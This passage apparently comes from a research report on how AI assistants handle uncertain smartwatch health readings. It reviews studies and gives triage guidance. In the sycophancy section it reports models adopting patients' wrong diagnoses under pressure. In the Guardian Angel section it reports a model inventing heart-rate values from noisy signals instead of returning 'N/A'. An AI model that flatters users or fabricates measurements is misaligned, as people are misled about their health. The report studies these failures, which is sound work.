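Fowler's test shows that the failure happens but not how often, because he used one record and two products. He also doesn't name the model versions behind them. Because he is healthy, his experiment could reveal false alarms but not false reassurance. Topol warned that the same randomness could lead an assistant to tell an unhealthy person that they are healthy.

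The evidence that the grades are unstable is stronger than the evidence that the F was wrong. No reference method exists for a letter grade, so the only evidence against the F is the opinions of two doctors. The instability is clear without a reference method, because the same record received both an F and a B, and both grades can't be right.

The form of the question also contributed, because Fowler asked for a letter grade, which cannot show a margin of error. But both chatbots declined to estimate the age at which he would die, and they could have declined to grade his heart on the same grounds. They could instead have given a range and named the measurements that made it wide.

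OpenAI has since redesigned the health space, so Fowler's grades describe a January beta, and nobody should quote them as ChatGPT's current behaviour.

### Which monitors assistants recommend

An assistant that doubts a watch's blood pressure reading will usually suggest checking it with an arm cuff, and many users will then ask which cuff to buy. *Don't Trust AI For Blood Pressure Monitor Recommendations, Study Warns* (Thompson, October 2026) describes a study in which three of four leading AI tools often suggested unvalidated monitors.

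An unvalidated cuff makes the check unreliable. Suppose the user whose watch read 168/104 buys one on an assistant's advice and gets 150/92. The second reading adds some information, but the user has no good reason to trust either reading over the other. If the cuff reads 15 mmHg too low, the user may stop checking for high blood pressure even though the watch reading was a good reason to check.

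The study is about shopping advice, so it doesn't show how the same tools would treat a reading from one of those monitors. It does suggest that the tools often fail to use public evidence about devices, even when the only question is which device to trust. A shopper can usually choose a validated monitor without giving anything up.

This should be the easiest failure in this section to correct. An assistant with web search could look a monitor up on validatebp.org or STRIDE BP before naming it, without having to estimate any sensor's error. Sellers' pages and shopping guides are a likely source of the bad suggestions because they promote popular models and freely use terms such as "accurate" and "FDA registered", but this is a guess.

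### Explanations that go beyond the data

Users also ask why a reading changed. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) examines how language models answer that question. It introduces the term **epistemic overreach** for an explanation that implies more than the sensor data can justify. For example, a model that attributes a bad night to stress overreaches if nothing in the data pointed to stress, even if stress was the cause.

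The researchers took their cases from three long-running studies of US college students: StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience. They selected 829 of the days on which a student's activity, sleep or self-reported mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. For each day, a model received the student's baseline and the data for that day and the two before it.

The researchers varied the amount of data in three steps. The smallest set held only activity, sleep and mood. The next added signs of social contact and phone use, such as calls and conversations. The largest also included the academic calendar and, in two of the studies, location. They also used two prompts, an open one that asked what might have caused the unusual day and a bounded one that added instructions to stay within the listed evidence, acknowledge missing data, separate observation from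 inference and express uncertainty.

Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, generated 14,922 explanations, covering each day's data under every combination. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each explanation on 16 yes-or-no questions. The overreach score is the share of questions answered yes, so 0 means no overreach and 1 means every kind of overreach in the questions.

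| Kind of overreach | What the questions look for | Share answered yes with the open prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cause (3 questions) | An unsupported cause; a coincidence treated as a cause; a mechanism that the data can't show | 30% to 39% |
| Confidence (3) | Speculation stated as fact; too little hedging; a broad conclusion from a few days | 23% to 26% |
| Diagnosis (3) | An unsupported condition; an unsupported state of mind; a problem made to sound more serious than the data suggest | 17% to 22% |
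| Missing context (3) | Relevant gaps left unmentioned; missing data treated as normal; circumstances assumed without evidence | 2% to 4% |
| Timing (4) | Events in the wrong order; evidence attached to the wrong day; a later event blamed for an earlier one; other impossible timing of cause and effect | Almost none |

With the open prompt, the mean score was 0.168 in StudentLife, 0.139 in GLOBEM and 0.142 in CollegeExperience, or between two and three of the 16 faults per explanation. With the bounded prompt, the means fell to 0.098, 0.083 and 0.090, or about one and a half faults. The scores are low partly because the four timing questions almost never detected a fault. Without those questions, the open-prompt mean in StudentLife would be about 0.22.

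The bounded prompt affected the models differently. GPT-5-nano had the highest scores without it, at 0.20 to 0.21, and its scores fell by about 60% with it. Qwen improved by only 6% to 18%. Llama overreached least without the prompt, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its staying closer to the record, while the other two more often wrote fuller stories. An instruction to respect the evidence is therefore worth including, but its effect on one model is a poor predictor of its effect on another.

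### Why more data and softer wording didn't solve it

Giving the models more data did not consistently help. In StudentLife, the open-prompt scores barely changed across the three amounts of data (0.170, 0.167 and 0.168). In the other two datasets, the average fell from 0.164 to 0.125 and from 0.165 to 0.102, but most of the drop came from Llama. GPT-5-nano's score was slightly higher with the fullest data than with the sparsest in all three datasets.

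Zhu and colleagues explain this by saying that context can replace speculation or supply material for it. Risk was highest where the data were detailed enough to suggest a plausible explanation but not to establish it. StudentLife, for example, includes students' classes and deadlines, so if a student slept four hours the night before a deadline, a model can convincingly attribute the short night to workload. The record shows that the two coincided, but not that one caused the other, and the student may have been at a party.

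This matters for the connected assistants that companies launched in 2026, which can combine watch data with medical records and other apps. If a user's watch shows a blood pressure of 168/104 on the day of a job interview, the assistant could attribute the reading to the interview. The user may then stop asking whether their blood pressure is always that high or whether the watch is wrong.

Softer wording has a similar weakness, because it can still introduce an unsupported cause. "This may reflect stress" does so when nothing in the data concerns stress. When the reading itself is doubtful, an assistant can also hedge the wrong claim. "Your high blood pressure might be due to poor sleep" expresses doubt about the cause but treats the measurement as accurate. The bounded prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses most consistently, and overconfidence less consistently.

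The audit has limits as evidence about device readings. The judge assessed each explanation against the recorded data, so it could not penalise a model for accepting a faulty reading. A claim that someone slept five hours would pass if the tracker had recorded five hours. The open prompt was also a question about the cause, which makes invented causes more likely, though users do ask that question.

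The scoring involves judgment too. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. Their scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, more than the effect of the bounded prompt. Averaging over thousands of explanations reduces the effect of random disagreement, but the reported check compares the two researchers with each other, so it doesn't show whether the judging model consistently scored too high or too low. Larger and newer models may well overreach less, but the audit can't determine that either.

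### Computing from a record and interpreting it

In *WearableQA*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out what is in a long record. Their benchmark, which Meta released in September, has 4,084 multiple-choice questions about 200 real people. Each person has up to 500 days of data on 16 daily measures, including resting heart rate, sleep and estimated VO2 max, along with a panel of blood results. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score 10%.

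About two-thirds of the questions require computation, such as finding a trend, spotting an anomaly or working out how long a signal took to recover. The rest are about what a pattern means for health. Fourteen models scored between 19.6% and 72.9% overall, and the table shows five of them.

| Model | Computing from the record | Interpreting it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 67.8% | 72.9% |
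| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.3% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.0% | 63.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 33.8% | 59.8% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 53.5% | 34.7% |

Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at interpretation than at computation. An assistant that is weaker at computation can wrongly calculate that a user's resting heart rate has risen, then give a sensible explanation of what a rise might mean. Because the explanation is sensible, the user has little reason to check the calculation.

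Some models seem to have relied on typical patterns instead of the person's data. Lee and colleagues asked models how strongly two signals moved together in a particular person. A model could guess the answer for pairs such as steps and active calories, which are linked almost by definition, but had to check the data for pairs such as resting heart rate and stress level. Although the links were equally strong in both groups, GPT-5.4 was right on 63% of the predictable pairs and 15% of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 98% and 94%, so not all models have this weakness.

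GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether it received the numbers in rows, columns or a table, but its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 36.6% when it received a separate chart for each signal instead. Many users share readings as screenshots of charts, so an assistant may be more accurate if it asks for the numbers.

Letting GPT-5.4 run Python code on the record helped far more. Its overall score rose to 71.3%. Its computation score rose from 45.0% to 72.9%, while its interpretation score rose by less than 5 points. Kodathala and colleagues also found a gain when tested code did the arithmetic.

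These results are the most likely to be out of date, because newer models have appeared since and an assistant that runs code avoids most of the problem. But even a perfect score would not show whether the device is accurate, because the answer key is based on the assumption that the recorded values are correct.

### When the language model is the instrument

In all the cases so far, a device produced the number and a model interpreted it. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardian Angel, a system in which the model does both. Its hardware is a screenless wristband made from about $13 of parts for low- and middle-income countries. The wristband sends its data to the cloud, and the user gets explanations and advice through WhatsApp.

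Every reading starts with four seconds of raw data on the red and infrared light returning from the skin, the wearer's movement, and temperature. The system passes this data to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with a prompt that asks for the heart rate and oxygen saturation "you think it represents". The model returns an estimate without following a fixed procedure for finding pulses, and nobody can inspect how it reached that estimate.

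Ahsan and colleagues tested this on 1,003 segments from a public dataset of 22 healthy people, against an open-source algorithm that rejects poor signals.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Conventional algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with a heart rate and oxygen value | 100% | 70.29% |
| Average heart rate error (beats per minute) | 11.96 | 22.49 |
| Average oxygen error (percentage points) | 1.39 | 2.30 |

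The model was more accurate than this algorithm, even though the algorithm's errors cover only the segments it accepted. But the algorithm is a weak baseline. Wearables typically measure resting heart rate to within about 2 beats per minute, although this dataset also includes people walking and running. Four seconds is also a very short time for counting a pulse, since one miscounted beat changes the result by 15 beats per minute.

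Like the KC08 watch's result, the oxygen result is weaker than it looks because everyone in the sample was healthy. Always answering 97% could have given a similar average error, and the researchers didn't compare the model with that guess.

The 100% in the first row is a warning sign. The prompt allowed the model to return "N/A" for invalid data, but it never did, even for the roughly 300 segments that the algorithm rejected. Ahsan and colleagues say they wanted a continuous record, and they distinguish coverage from accuracy. But a user who sees a blank reading has a reason to tighten the strap and try again, while a made-up 74 looks exactly like a measured one. They also ran the model at a high randomness setting, so the same burst could produce a different heart rate on a second attempt.

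The band and the model together are an unvalidated device by the definition used so far. Ahsan and colleagues state that the values are not clinical-grade and must not guide diagnosis or treatment. A newer model might estimate better, but it would need its own test, because any change of model makes the old test obsolete, just as a firmware update can for a watch.

People tend to believe such readings. Twenty university students wore the band for four days, and the system sent them about 2,000 scheduled summaries and nearly as many recommendations. Their average trust in AI rose from 3.25 to 3.80 on a five-point scale. High heart rate readings shocked one student, who concluded that their own judgment was "quite wrong". The study measured what users thought and understood, but it did not check whether the band's readings during those four days were right.

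An assistant that interprets its own estimates has no independent source that would prompt it to question them. If GPT-4o-mini produces a heart rate of 130 from noise, another model may explain the result flawlessly even though the number is meaningless. Any system built this way should label the number as a model's estimate and keep the signal quality alongside it.

### Four failures with different remedies

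The failures in these studies fall into four kinds, and a reply to the 168/104 reading could contain any of them.

| Failure | What it would look like | Have newer models overtaken the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed device limits | The assistant names a stage of hypertension without asking which watch the user has. | Probably not for monitor recommendations, which date from October. For VO2 max and changes of watch, the evidence is one test of January products. |
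| Invented causes | It blames work stress because the calendar shows a deadline. | Unknown. The audit covered three small models. |
| Instability | It suggests a check this week in one conversation and dismisses the reading in the next. | Unknown. OpenAI promised steadier answers after January. |
| Arithmetic errors | It miscalculates the average of the past month's readings. | Very likely, where the assistant can run code. |

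Fixing one of these failures can leave the others in place. If ChatGPT had given Fowler an F every time, its grade would have been consistent but still wrong. A model that stops inventing causes may still describe a false reading as a fact about the user's body. Missing a device's limits is the failure most relevant to this report, but it has the least evidence because both large studies treated the recorded data as true.

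Better arithmetic can make it harder to notice that an assistant has overlooked a device's limits. An assistant that can run code could average a month of readings from a biased watch, report a systolic pressure of 152.4 and draw a clean trend line through the readings, but the calculation would not reveal the bias.

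## When to rely on a reading and when to question it

An assistant that understands a watch's limits still has to decide what to tell a user who gets a blood pressure reading of 168/104 and feels fine. It can take the number at face value, decline to interpret it, or discuss it while saying how far to trust it. Each option has good arguments in its favor, and the choice depends partly on what the user plans to do with the answer.

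### Taking the number at face value

A user who asks about a watch's blood pressure reading of 168/104 wants to know what it means, and an assistant can explain that well. Believing a high reading also tends to lead to the right next step, because someone who thinks they have high blood pressure will probably get it measured properly. If the watch was wrong, they lose a few minutes with a cuff. There is also little reason to doubt some measures, such as resting heart rate, which is usually accurate to within about 2 beats per minute. Questioning a reading of 62 would waste the user's time.

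For blood pressure, this argument works only when the reading is high and leads to a check, because a normal reading gives the user no reason to check. The KC08 showed nearly everyone a normal result, so an assistant that relied on it would also reassure people with high blood pressure.

The argument also fails when the assistant bases further advice on the reading, such as advice about treatment. If a watch reads 20 mmHg too low and the user has just started blood pressure tablets, an assistant that defers to the watch will say the tablets are working, even if they aren't.

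### Declining to interpret it

An assistant can't examine the user or inspect the watch, and it usually doesn't know how inaccurate the device is. The American and European heart associations advise against basing clinical decisions on cuffless blood pressure readings. A fluent explanation can also make an inaccurate reading more convincing. It may therefore seem safest to say nothing about the reading and send the user to a doctor.

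Many users won't take a reading to a doctor. EMARKETER, a market research company, reports that 95% of wearable users say they would share their data with a medical professional to monitor their heart health. But McNeal (2026), in *Everyone says they want to share wearable data with doctors*, describes a survey repeated in 2020, 2022 and 2024 in which few people actually shared their data. Willingness to share fell over that period, even as more people used wearables.

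If an assistant refuses to interpret a reading, the user may have to do it without help. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,111 US adults and found that half have at least some difficulty judging whether health information is accurate, and 54% struggle to know what to trust when sources conflict.

Declining to interpret a reading makes sense when the number contains no usable information, as with a glucose value from a watch that has no separate glucose sensor. Even then, the assistant should explain why and tell the user how to get a real measurement. It can also decline to use a reading for one purpose, such as choosing a dose, and still discuss its other uses.

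### Discussing it with stated doubt

Stating the doubt alongside a reading preserves the information it contains and tells the user how far to trust it. The main risk is that users stop noticing the warnings. If every reply includes "wearables can be inaccurate", the warning doesn't help users distinguish a reliable resting heart rate from an unreliable cuffless blood pressure reading. Someone who has read it twenty times can also use it as an excuse to ignore an irregular-rhythm alert.

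*Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) cites evidence that hospital clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts and similar notifications. People could learn to skip caveats in a chatbot's replies in the same way, although these caveats aren't pop-up alerts.

An assistant can reduce this risk by stating a doubt only when it affects what the user should do, and by making the doubt specific. "Your watch's heart rate is probably right, but its blood pressure could be off by 20 points" helps the user distinguish the more reliable reading from the less reliable one in a way that a general disclaimer doesn't.

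Doubt about a reading can also make an anxious user more anxious. Berg, in *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables*, quotes the psychiatrist Jonathan Martin, who says that when patients with atrial fibrillation worry about an alert, their heart rate rises, which can bring on or prolong an irregular rhythm. A reply that only says the reading may be wrong could lead such a user to measure again and again. The assistant should say how and when to find out whether the reading is right, so that the user has a reason to stop checking the watch.

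With those conditions, stated doubt is the best default for a reading that isn't urgent.

### How far users and doctors trust wearables

Many users already trust their device when they ask an assistant about it. According to EMARKETER, 61% of wearable owners are confident in the accuracy of diagnoses or treatments based on their device's heart data. Only 9% of healthcare providers find more than three-quarters of the data from consumer wearables useful. The two questions differ, and the 9% excludes providers who find, for example, half of the data useful, so the gap in trust may be smaller than these figures suggest.

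Doctors' views are more mixed than that 9% suggests. The American Medical Association's *AMA Multi-Country Study on Consumer Wearable Data in Clinical Practice* (2026) surveyed 2,222 physicians in the United States, Canada and four European countries between January and early March. Of these, 82% use a wearable themselves, and only 3% had never reviewed a patient's wearable data. About three-quarters saw at least some advantage for patient care, but no more than 6% in any country had made the data part of their clinical workflow.

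Accuracy was one of the obstacles, with the share of physicians very or extremely concerned about it ranging from 31% in Germany to 44% in Canada. About half said that regulatory clearance strongly influences their trust in a device's accuracy or is essential to it. Clearance doesn't require a device to pass a formal validation protocol, so some doctors may overestimate what it shows.

A user who takes only a watch reading to an appointment may therefore find that the doctor gives it little weight. In every country surveyed, physicians whose patients asked about wearable data more often also acted on it more often. This is a correlation in self-reported answers, so it doesn't prove that asking works, but asking takes little effort. An assistant can suggest that the user raise the reading directly and also bring a list of arm-cuff readings.

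### What the user plans to do with the answer

The more harm a decision could cause if the reading is wrong, and the harder that harm would be to undo, the stronger the evidence needed to rely on the reading.

| Purpose | Evidence needed | Reply to a watch reading of 168/104 |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Little, if the assistant states the uncertainty | Explain the two numbers and say that a true average at that level would be high. |
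| Change of habit | A plausible reading, if the change is safe and worthwhile anyway | Encourage the user to walk more, without presenting the watch as proof of a problem. |
| Diagnosis | Repeated readings from a validated device, interpreted by a clinician | Suggest arm-cuff readings over several days. |
| Change of medicine | The same readings, and a decision by the prescriber | Tell the user to keep the dose as it is and contact the prescriber with the cuff readings. |

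Regular walking is good for most people whether their systolic pressure is 150 or 168, so an error of 18 mmHg hardly matters when deciding whether to walk. Some other everyday choices need better evidence. A hiker with a headache who keeps climbing because a ring shows 97% blood oxygen could be seriously harmed if the ring is wrong.

Users should not start, stop or change a medicine based only on an unvalidated reading, whether it is reassuring or alarming. A user whose watch has shown 112/70 for a month may want to stop taking blood pressure tablets, but a watch like the KC08 would show almost anyone a similar result. Another user might take an extra tablet after seeing 168, and faint because their true pressure was 125. Martin tells patients not to use wearables to make a diagnosis or decide on treatment.

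Symptoms or a doctor's plan can justify acting when a reading by itself would not. A user who feels dizzy on new tablets and sees a blood pressure of 95/60 on a watch should contact the prescriber promptly, because the dizziness is a good reason to call whatever the watch shows. If a user has a doctor's written plan for adjusting a dose based on home readings, the assistant should ask which monitor the plan specifies, since the doctor probably didn't mean an optical watch.

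### Which questions to ask, and when to stop

The assistant should ask a question only if the answer could change its advice, starting with the questions whose answers could change it most and soonest.

1. **Symptoms.** These come first because they can make a case urgent, whatever the quality of the device. They can also make some readings more credible. Breathlessness supports a low oxygen reading, for example. But high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so feeling fine is no evidence that 168/104 is wrong. The assistant should ask about pregnancy at the same time, because it also changes the urgency.
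2. **Device and model.** The model name tells the assistant whether the watch has an inflatable cuff and lets it look for a validation study. It may also reveal that the number came from another sensor, as happens with glucose.
3. **How the user took the reading.** Movement and posture can distort cuffless readings, as Cohen and colleagues note. With a wrist cuff, every 10 cm that the wrist hangs below the heart adds about 8 mmHg. If the device needs calibration, the assistant should also ask when the user last did it.
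4. **Earlier readings.** The assistant should ask for all the recent readings, since the user may have sent only the highest. One reading from a validated arm cuff is more useful than many repeats on the watch, which share its bias.
5. **Known conditions and medicines.** These affect how likely the reading is to be true and whom the user should contact. Someone already on blood pressure tablets should speak to the prescriber, while someone without a diagnosis first needs to find out whether they have high blood pressure.

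If the user has linked their health records, the assistant can look up some of these answers. It should still confirm the medicines, because the list may be out of date.

The assistant should stop asking questions once no likely answer would change the advice. If a user's watch reads 168/104 and they have no symptoms, the next step is to measure with a validated upper-arm cuff, regardless of how good the watch is or whether the user had just climbed the stairs. The assistant can give that advice in its first reply and ask only the questions that would refine it.

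An assistant can also give conditional advice instead of asking a question. For example, "If you are pregnant, call your maternity team now" is useful even if the user never writes back. If an assistant asks five questions before giving any advice, some users will stop replying before they get any.

### Project Hermes: checking a signal by asking about symptoms

Project Hermes is a program that questions the user after a wearable has flagged a possible problem. Chakraborty tested it on migraine. A simple detector flagged a possible attack when the user's heart rate variability fell well below its usual level, or when they slept badly or reported high stress. Hermes then chose questions from a prepared list in which each answer had a likelihood ratio. A language model, GPT-4, only put the questions into natural wording.

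After each reply, Hermes multiplied the odds of a migraine by the likelihood ratio for that answer. It sent an alert if the probability rose above 70%, stopped without an alert if it fell below 20%, and otherwise asked another question, up to a limit of five. If the probability was still between 20% and 70% after five questions, it sent no alert. Chakraborty suggests that for more dangerous conditions, such as cardiac events, an unresolved case should go to a clinician instead.

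One morning, the participant's low heart rate variability started the process, putting the probability of a migraine at 45%. The probability fell to 29% when she reported no visual disturbances, rose to 57% when she said light was bothering her, and reached 84% when she reported mild throbbing on one side of her head. Hermes then sent an alert, and she logged a migraine 1.7 hours later.

The first question was a poor choice because the participant had a diagnosis of migraine without aura (the visual disturbance that precedes some attacks), so her "no" carried almost no information. Without that "no", her answer about light would have brought the probability to 72%, and the alert would have gone out more than an hour earlier. An assistant that knows a user's history can avoid such questions.

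Over 60 days the detector flagged 47 possible attacks, and 18 of them were migraines. Chakraborty compared Hermes with three simpler approaches:

| Approach | Migraines caught (of 18) | False alerts | Questions per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on every signal | 18 | 29 | 0 |
| Require two warning signs instead of one | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Ask the same five questions every time | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Hermes | 16 | 2 | 3.2 on average |

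Choosing each question based on earlier answers seems to have worked better than a fixed list and required fewer questions. The first question typically reduced uncertainty more than three times as much as the fifth, which also supports stopping early. The participant rated the burden of answering as low, but said she sometimes wanted a plain yes or no without answering any questions.

This is weak evidence, because it comes from one woman who answered the questions and kept the diary used to judge which answers were right. The paper's figures also conflict. The abstract gives a 34% reduction in the false positive rate, but the results give a 93% reduction in false alarms. The main table lists 16 alerts, but its correct and false alerts add up to 18.

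Hermes asks about head pain, which helps to establish whether a migraine is starting but can't show whether the watch measured heart rate variability correctly. The method works for migraine because migraine causes symptoms. But in one of the two attacks Hermes missed, the participant answered "no" to all five questions and the migraine began five hours later. With high blood pressure, users would usually report no symptoms, so a program that dropped an alert whenever the user felt well would discard most of the true alerts.

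### When the user insists

Users sometimes dispute an assistant's assessment of a reading. One may insist that an expensive watch can't be wrong and ask for help adjusting a dose. Another may say that a reading of 168 must be a glitch because they run every day. An assistant may agree with either user because of **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. No published study appears to have measured sycophancy with readings of doubtful accuracy, but several have measured it with other medical questions, and one with sensor data known to be correct.

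In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 written cases and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a belief about the cause three times without adding medical information. When the patient named a wrong diagnosis, the models made it their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations on average, and in 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was a plausible alternative.

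One of the simulated patients, the Diagnosis Avoider, rejects a diagnosis out of fear and argues for a more acceptable one, much like the user who wants 168 to be a glitch. The models adopted the beliefs of this patient and two others in 12.6% to 21.9% of conversations. They adopted the beliefs of another patient, who claimed to have a rare disease and to have been dismissed by doctors, in 43.0%.

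When a patient voiced only mild doubt, without suggesting another diagnosis, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations. Some of those changes may have corrected a mistake, but on exam-style cases every model became less accurate after a patient pressed a wrong belief. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models free users of Claude and ChatGPT had at the time, adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in only 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, but their accuracy still fell by about 12 percentage points. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may not apply to an assistant that reasons before it replies.

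In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models in 1.2 million trials. The models gave in to a false medical claim more often when the user challenged a correct answer (6.99% of trials) than when the claim was in the first message (2.53%). After a challenge, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson.

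These rates are much lower than those Manoranjan and colleagues found, probably because factual questions leave less room for doubt than diagnoses. We can't predict from either set of rates how often an assistant would give in about a watch. But Ping and colleagues also found that models gave in less often when their instructions contained the verified answer. An assistant that has already looked up the evidence on a watch may therefore be harder to talk out of its doubts.

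The form of the data can also determine whether a model's answer agrees with the sensor or the user. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, gave four small open models cases in which sensor data contradicted the user. The models' answers agreed with the user in about 90% to 100% of cases when the data were raw motion measurements, but in at most 15% when the data were labelled health readings, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a usual 65. In the cases with labelled readings, the answers often agreed with neither the sensor nor the user.

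The sensor was always right in that experiment, but an assistant can't assume the same of an unvalidated watch. Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should specify which source takes priority in each application. For consumer readings, it makes sense to give priority to the user on how they feel and what they were doing, and to test results on how accurate the device is. If a user feels short of breath and a ring shows 97% oxygen, the breathlessness should count for more.

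An assistant should change its answer when the user adds evidence about the reading, such as having just run for a bus, but not when the user only repeats a belief. A user's claim that the watch is never wrong counts as evidence only if they have compared it with a good cuff. If they still disagree, the assistant doesn't need to persuade the user, because a measurement with an arm cuff will settle the question.

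### Answering the 168/104 message

The user wrote that their smartwatch had just shown 168/104, that they felt fine, and that they wanted to know whether to worry. A good answer could be this short:

When a user reports a smartwatch blood pressure reading of 160/100 or more, the assistant should say that this would be high if it's accurate and suggest checking it within the next day or two. A single watch reading can be off by 20 points or more, so it can't show whether the user has high blood pressure. The assistant should recommend using a validated upper-arm cuff or having a pharmacy measure it. The user should sit quietly for five minutes first, then take two readings with their arm supported at heart height. If the readings are still 160/100 or more, they should contact their doctor that week. If the readings are lower, they should measure morning and evening for a week and show their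 doctor the results. The assistant should advise against changing any medicine because of the watch, and ask which watch it is and whether the user takes blood pressure tablets. It should also tell the user to call their maternity team immediately if they are pregnant or recently gave birth, and to call emergency services if they get chest pain, trouble breathing, confusion or weakness on one side.

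The advice comes before the two questions, so it helps even if the user doesn't reply, though the answers could refine it. If the watch has an inflatable cuff, repeating the reading while seated would be useful until the user can find an arm cuff. If the user takes tablets, they should contact the prescriber and mention any missed doses.

A deferential answer might read:

> You have stage 2 hypertension, probably because of stress at work. Cut down on salt, exercise more and ask your doctor to start you on medication.

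This response diagnoses a disease from one reading on an unknown watch. It attributes the problem to work, which the user never mentioned. It also recommends treatment without first suggesting a proper measurement. The advice on salt and exercise is reasonable for most people, which may make the diagnosis sound more reliable than it is.

A dismissive answer might read:

> Smartwatches can't measure blood pressure accurately, and you feel fine, so you don't need to worry. If you have concerns, you could talk to a healthcare professional.

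The first claim is too broad, because the watch might have an inflatable cuff and a good validation study. Feeling fine doesn't rule out high blood pressure. The last sentence gives no timescale and applies only if the user has concerns, which the assistant has just told them not to have. If the user's blood pressure really is 168/104, they now have less reason to check it than before they asked.

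## When an uncertain reading calls for urgent care

An assistant can be right to send a user to emergency care even when it thinks the reading is probably wrong, because missing an emergency can do far more harm than an unnecessary visit. Its advice should depend on both how likely the danger is and how much harm each mistake would do.

### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a user is in a danger that urgent care could avert. If the assistant sends the user to care and the danger is real, the user gains a benefit, B. If there is no danger, the trip has a cost, C. Over many similar users, the average gain from sending them is p × B − (1 − p) × C, which is positive when:

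p > C / (C + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. With C = 1 and B = 50, it is 1/51, or about 2%. At that probability, 50 people make a needless trip for each person who needed one, and the total burden of the needless trips equals the benefit of the needed one.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to emergency triage, which means deciding how urgently somebody needs care. The threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to make an unnecessary referral. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad, the threshold for referral is a one in eleven chance of an emergency.

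When the threshold for seeking care is low, even an unreliable device can justify action. Suppose 1% of users with a certain complaint are in danger, and a smart ring's alert is five times as common among them as among the rest. An alert then raises the probability of danger to about 5%. About 95 in 100 of these alerts are false, but the user should still seek care.

The rule also limits over-referral. Suppose 100,000 people who feel well report an alarming watch reading, and 100 of them are in immediate danger. Sending everyone to an emergency department would bring a benefit of 5,000 and a burden of 99,900. If an arm-cuff check has a burden of only 0.01 and finds all 100 people in time, it brings the same benefit with a total burden of about 1,000. The cuff check is better for this group, unless the people in danger can't wait for it.

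### Who could set the weights

Measurements alone can't determine B and C, because they express how much people value avoiding each kind of harm. Yamin and colleagues argue that no ratio between them is right everywhere. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, an anxious parent and a public insurer could each reasonably choose a different one. Hospitals already make such choices when they accept many false alarms in their stroke and sepsis protocols to avoid missing a case.

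The harms also fall on different people. A needless visit takes the user's time, causes worry and sometimes costs money. Other patients may wait longer, and *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites research linking crowded emergency departments with delayed care and worse outcomes. The company behind the assistant may fear being blamed for a missed emergency more than for adding to crowding.

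An assistant's behaviour implies weights even when nobody states them. Yamin and colleagues asked models how likely a patient was to need emergency care, separately asked for a recommendation, and calculated which ratio of weights best explained the answers. The implied ratio varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. When the prompt stated a ratio, the more capable models generally shifted their advice in the intended direction, though Claude models shifted less than the stated ratio required.

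A panel of clinicians and patients could choose and publish a default ratio for a consumer assistant. Users could then say how much of a burden a visit would be, which matters most in borderline cases. An assistant shouldn't try to calculate a probability for every message and compare it with 2%, because most of the models in the study ranked patients well by risk but gave poorly calibrated probabilities.

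### Why a normal reading must not cancel serious symptoms

An alarming reading from an unvalidated device can justify a check, because the check takes only a few minutes. Serious symptoms warrant care even when the device gives a normal reading, because mistakenly skipping care is far more harmful than doing an unnecessary check.

Suppose a user with chest pain has a 20% chance of needing emergency care, and their watch shows a blood pressure of 118/76. A normal reading would bring that chance below 2% only if it were more than 12 times as common in people without an emergency as in people with one. If 90% of people without an emergency got a normal reading, only about 7% of people with an emergency could get the same result. Nobody has shown that an unvalidated watch meets this standard. Even a perfect blood pressure monitor wouldn't meet it, because many people have normal blood pressure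 during a heart attack.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports how the chatbot responded to a description of a patient with suicidal thoughts who had a method in mind. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the description included only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal test results. Normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. This was one case with laboratory results, but a normal reading from a watch could have the same effect.

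### Very high blood pressure, with and without symptoms

A user who isn't pregnant, feels well and has no sign of acute organ damage doesn't usually need an emergency department, even if their watch is right in showing 190/125. The 2025 American guideline, as Cohen and Brady summarise it, recommends timely outpatient treatment with tablets for blood pressure above 180/120 when there is no sign of such damage.

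The assistant should tell this user to measure with a validated upper-arm cuff that day, at a pharmacy if necessary. If the cuff also reads above 180/120, they should call their doctor the same day. That deadline is a cautious interpretation of "timely".

The label "hypertensive crisis" can lead an assistant to send users with very high blood pressure readings to hospital. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Management of Elevated Blood Pressure in Acute Care*, the American Heart Association now avoids this term for hospital patients because it implies urgency that isn't present. Patient websites still use it. The hospital group Palm Beach Health Network labels any pressure above 180/120 a "hypertensive crisis (emergency)" but tells readers to call 911 if they also have concerning symptoms. An assistant that repeated the label without that condition would send many people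 to hospital needlessly.

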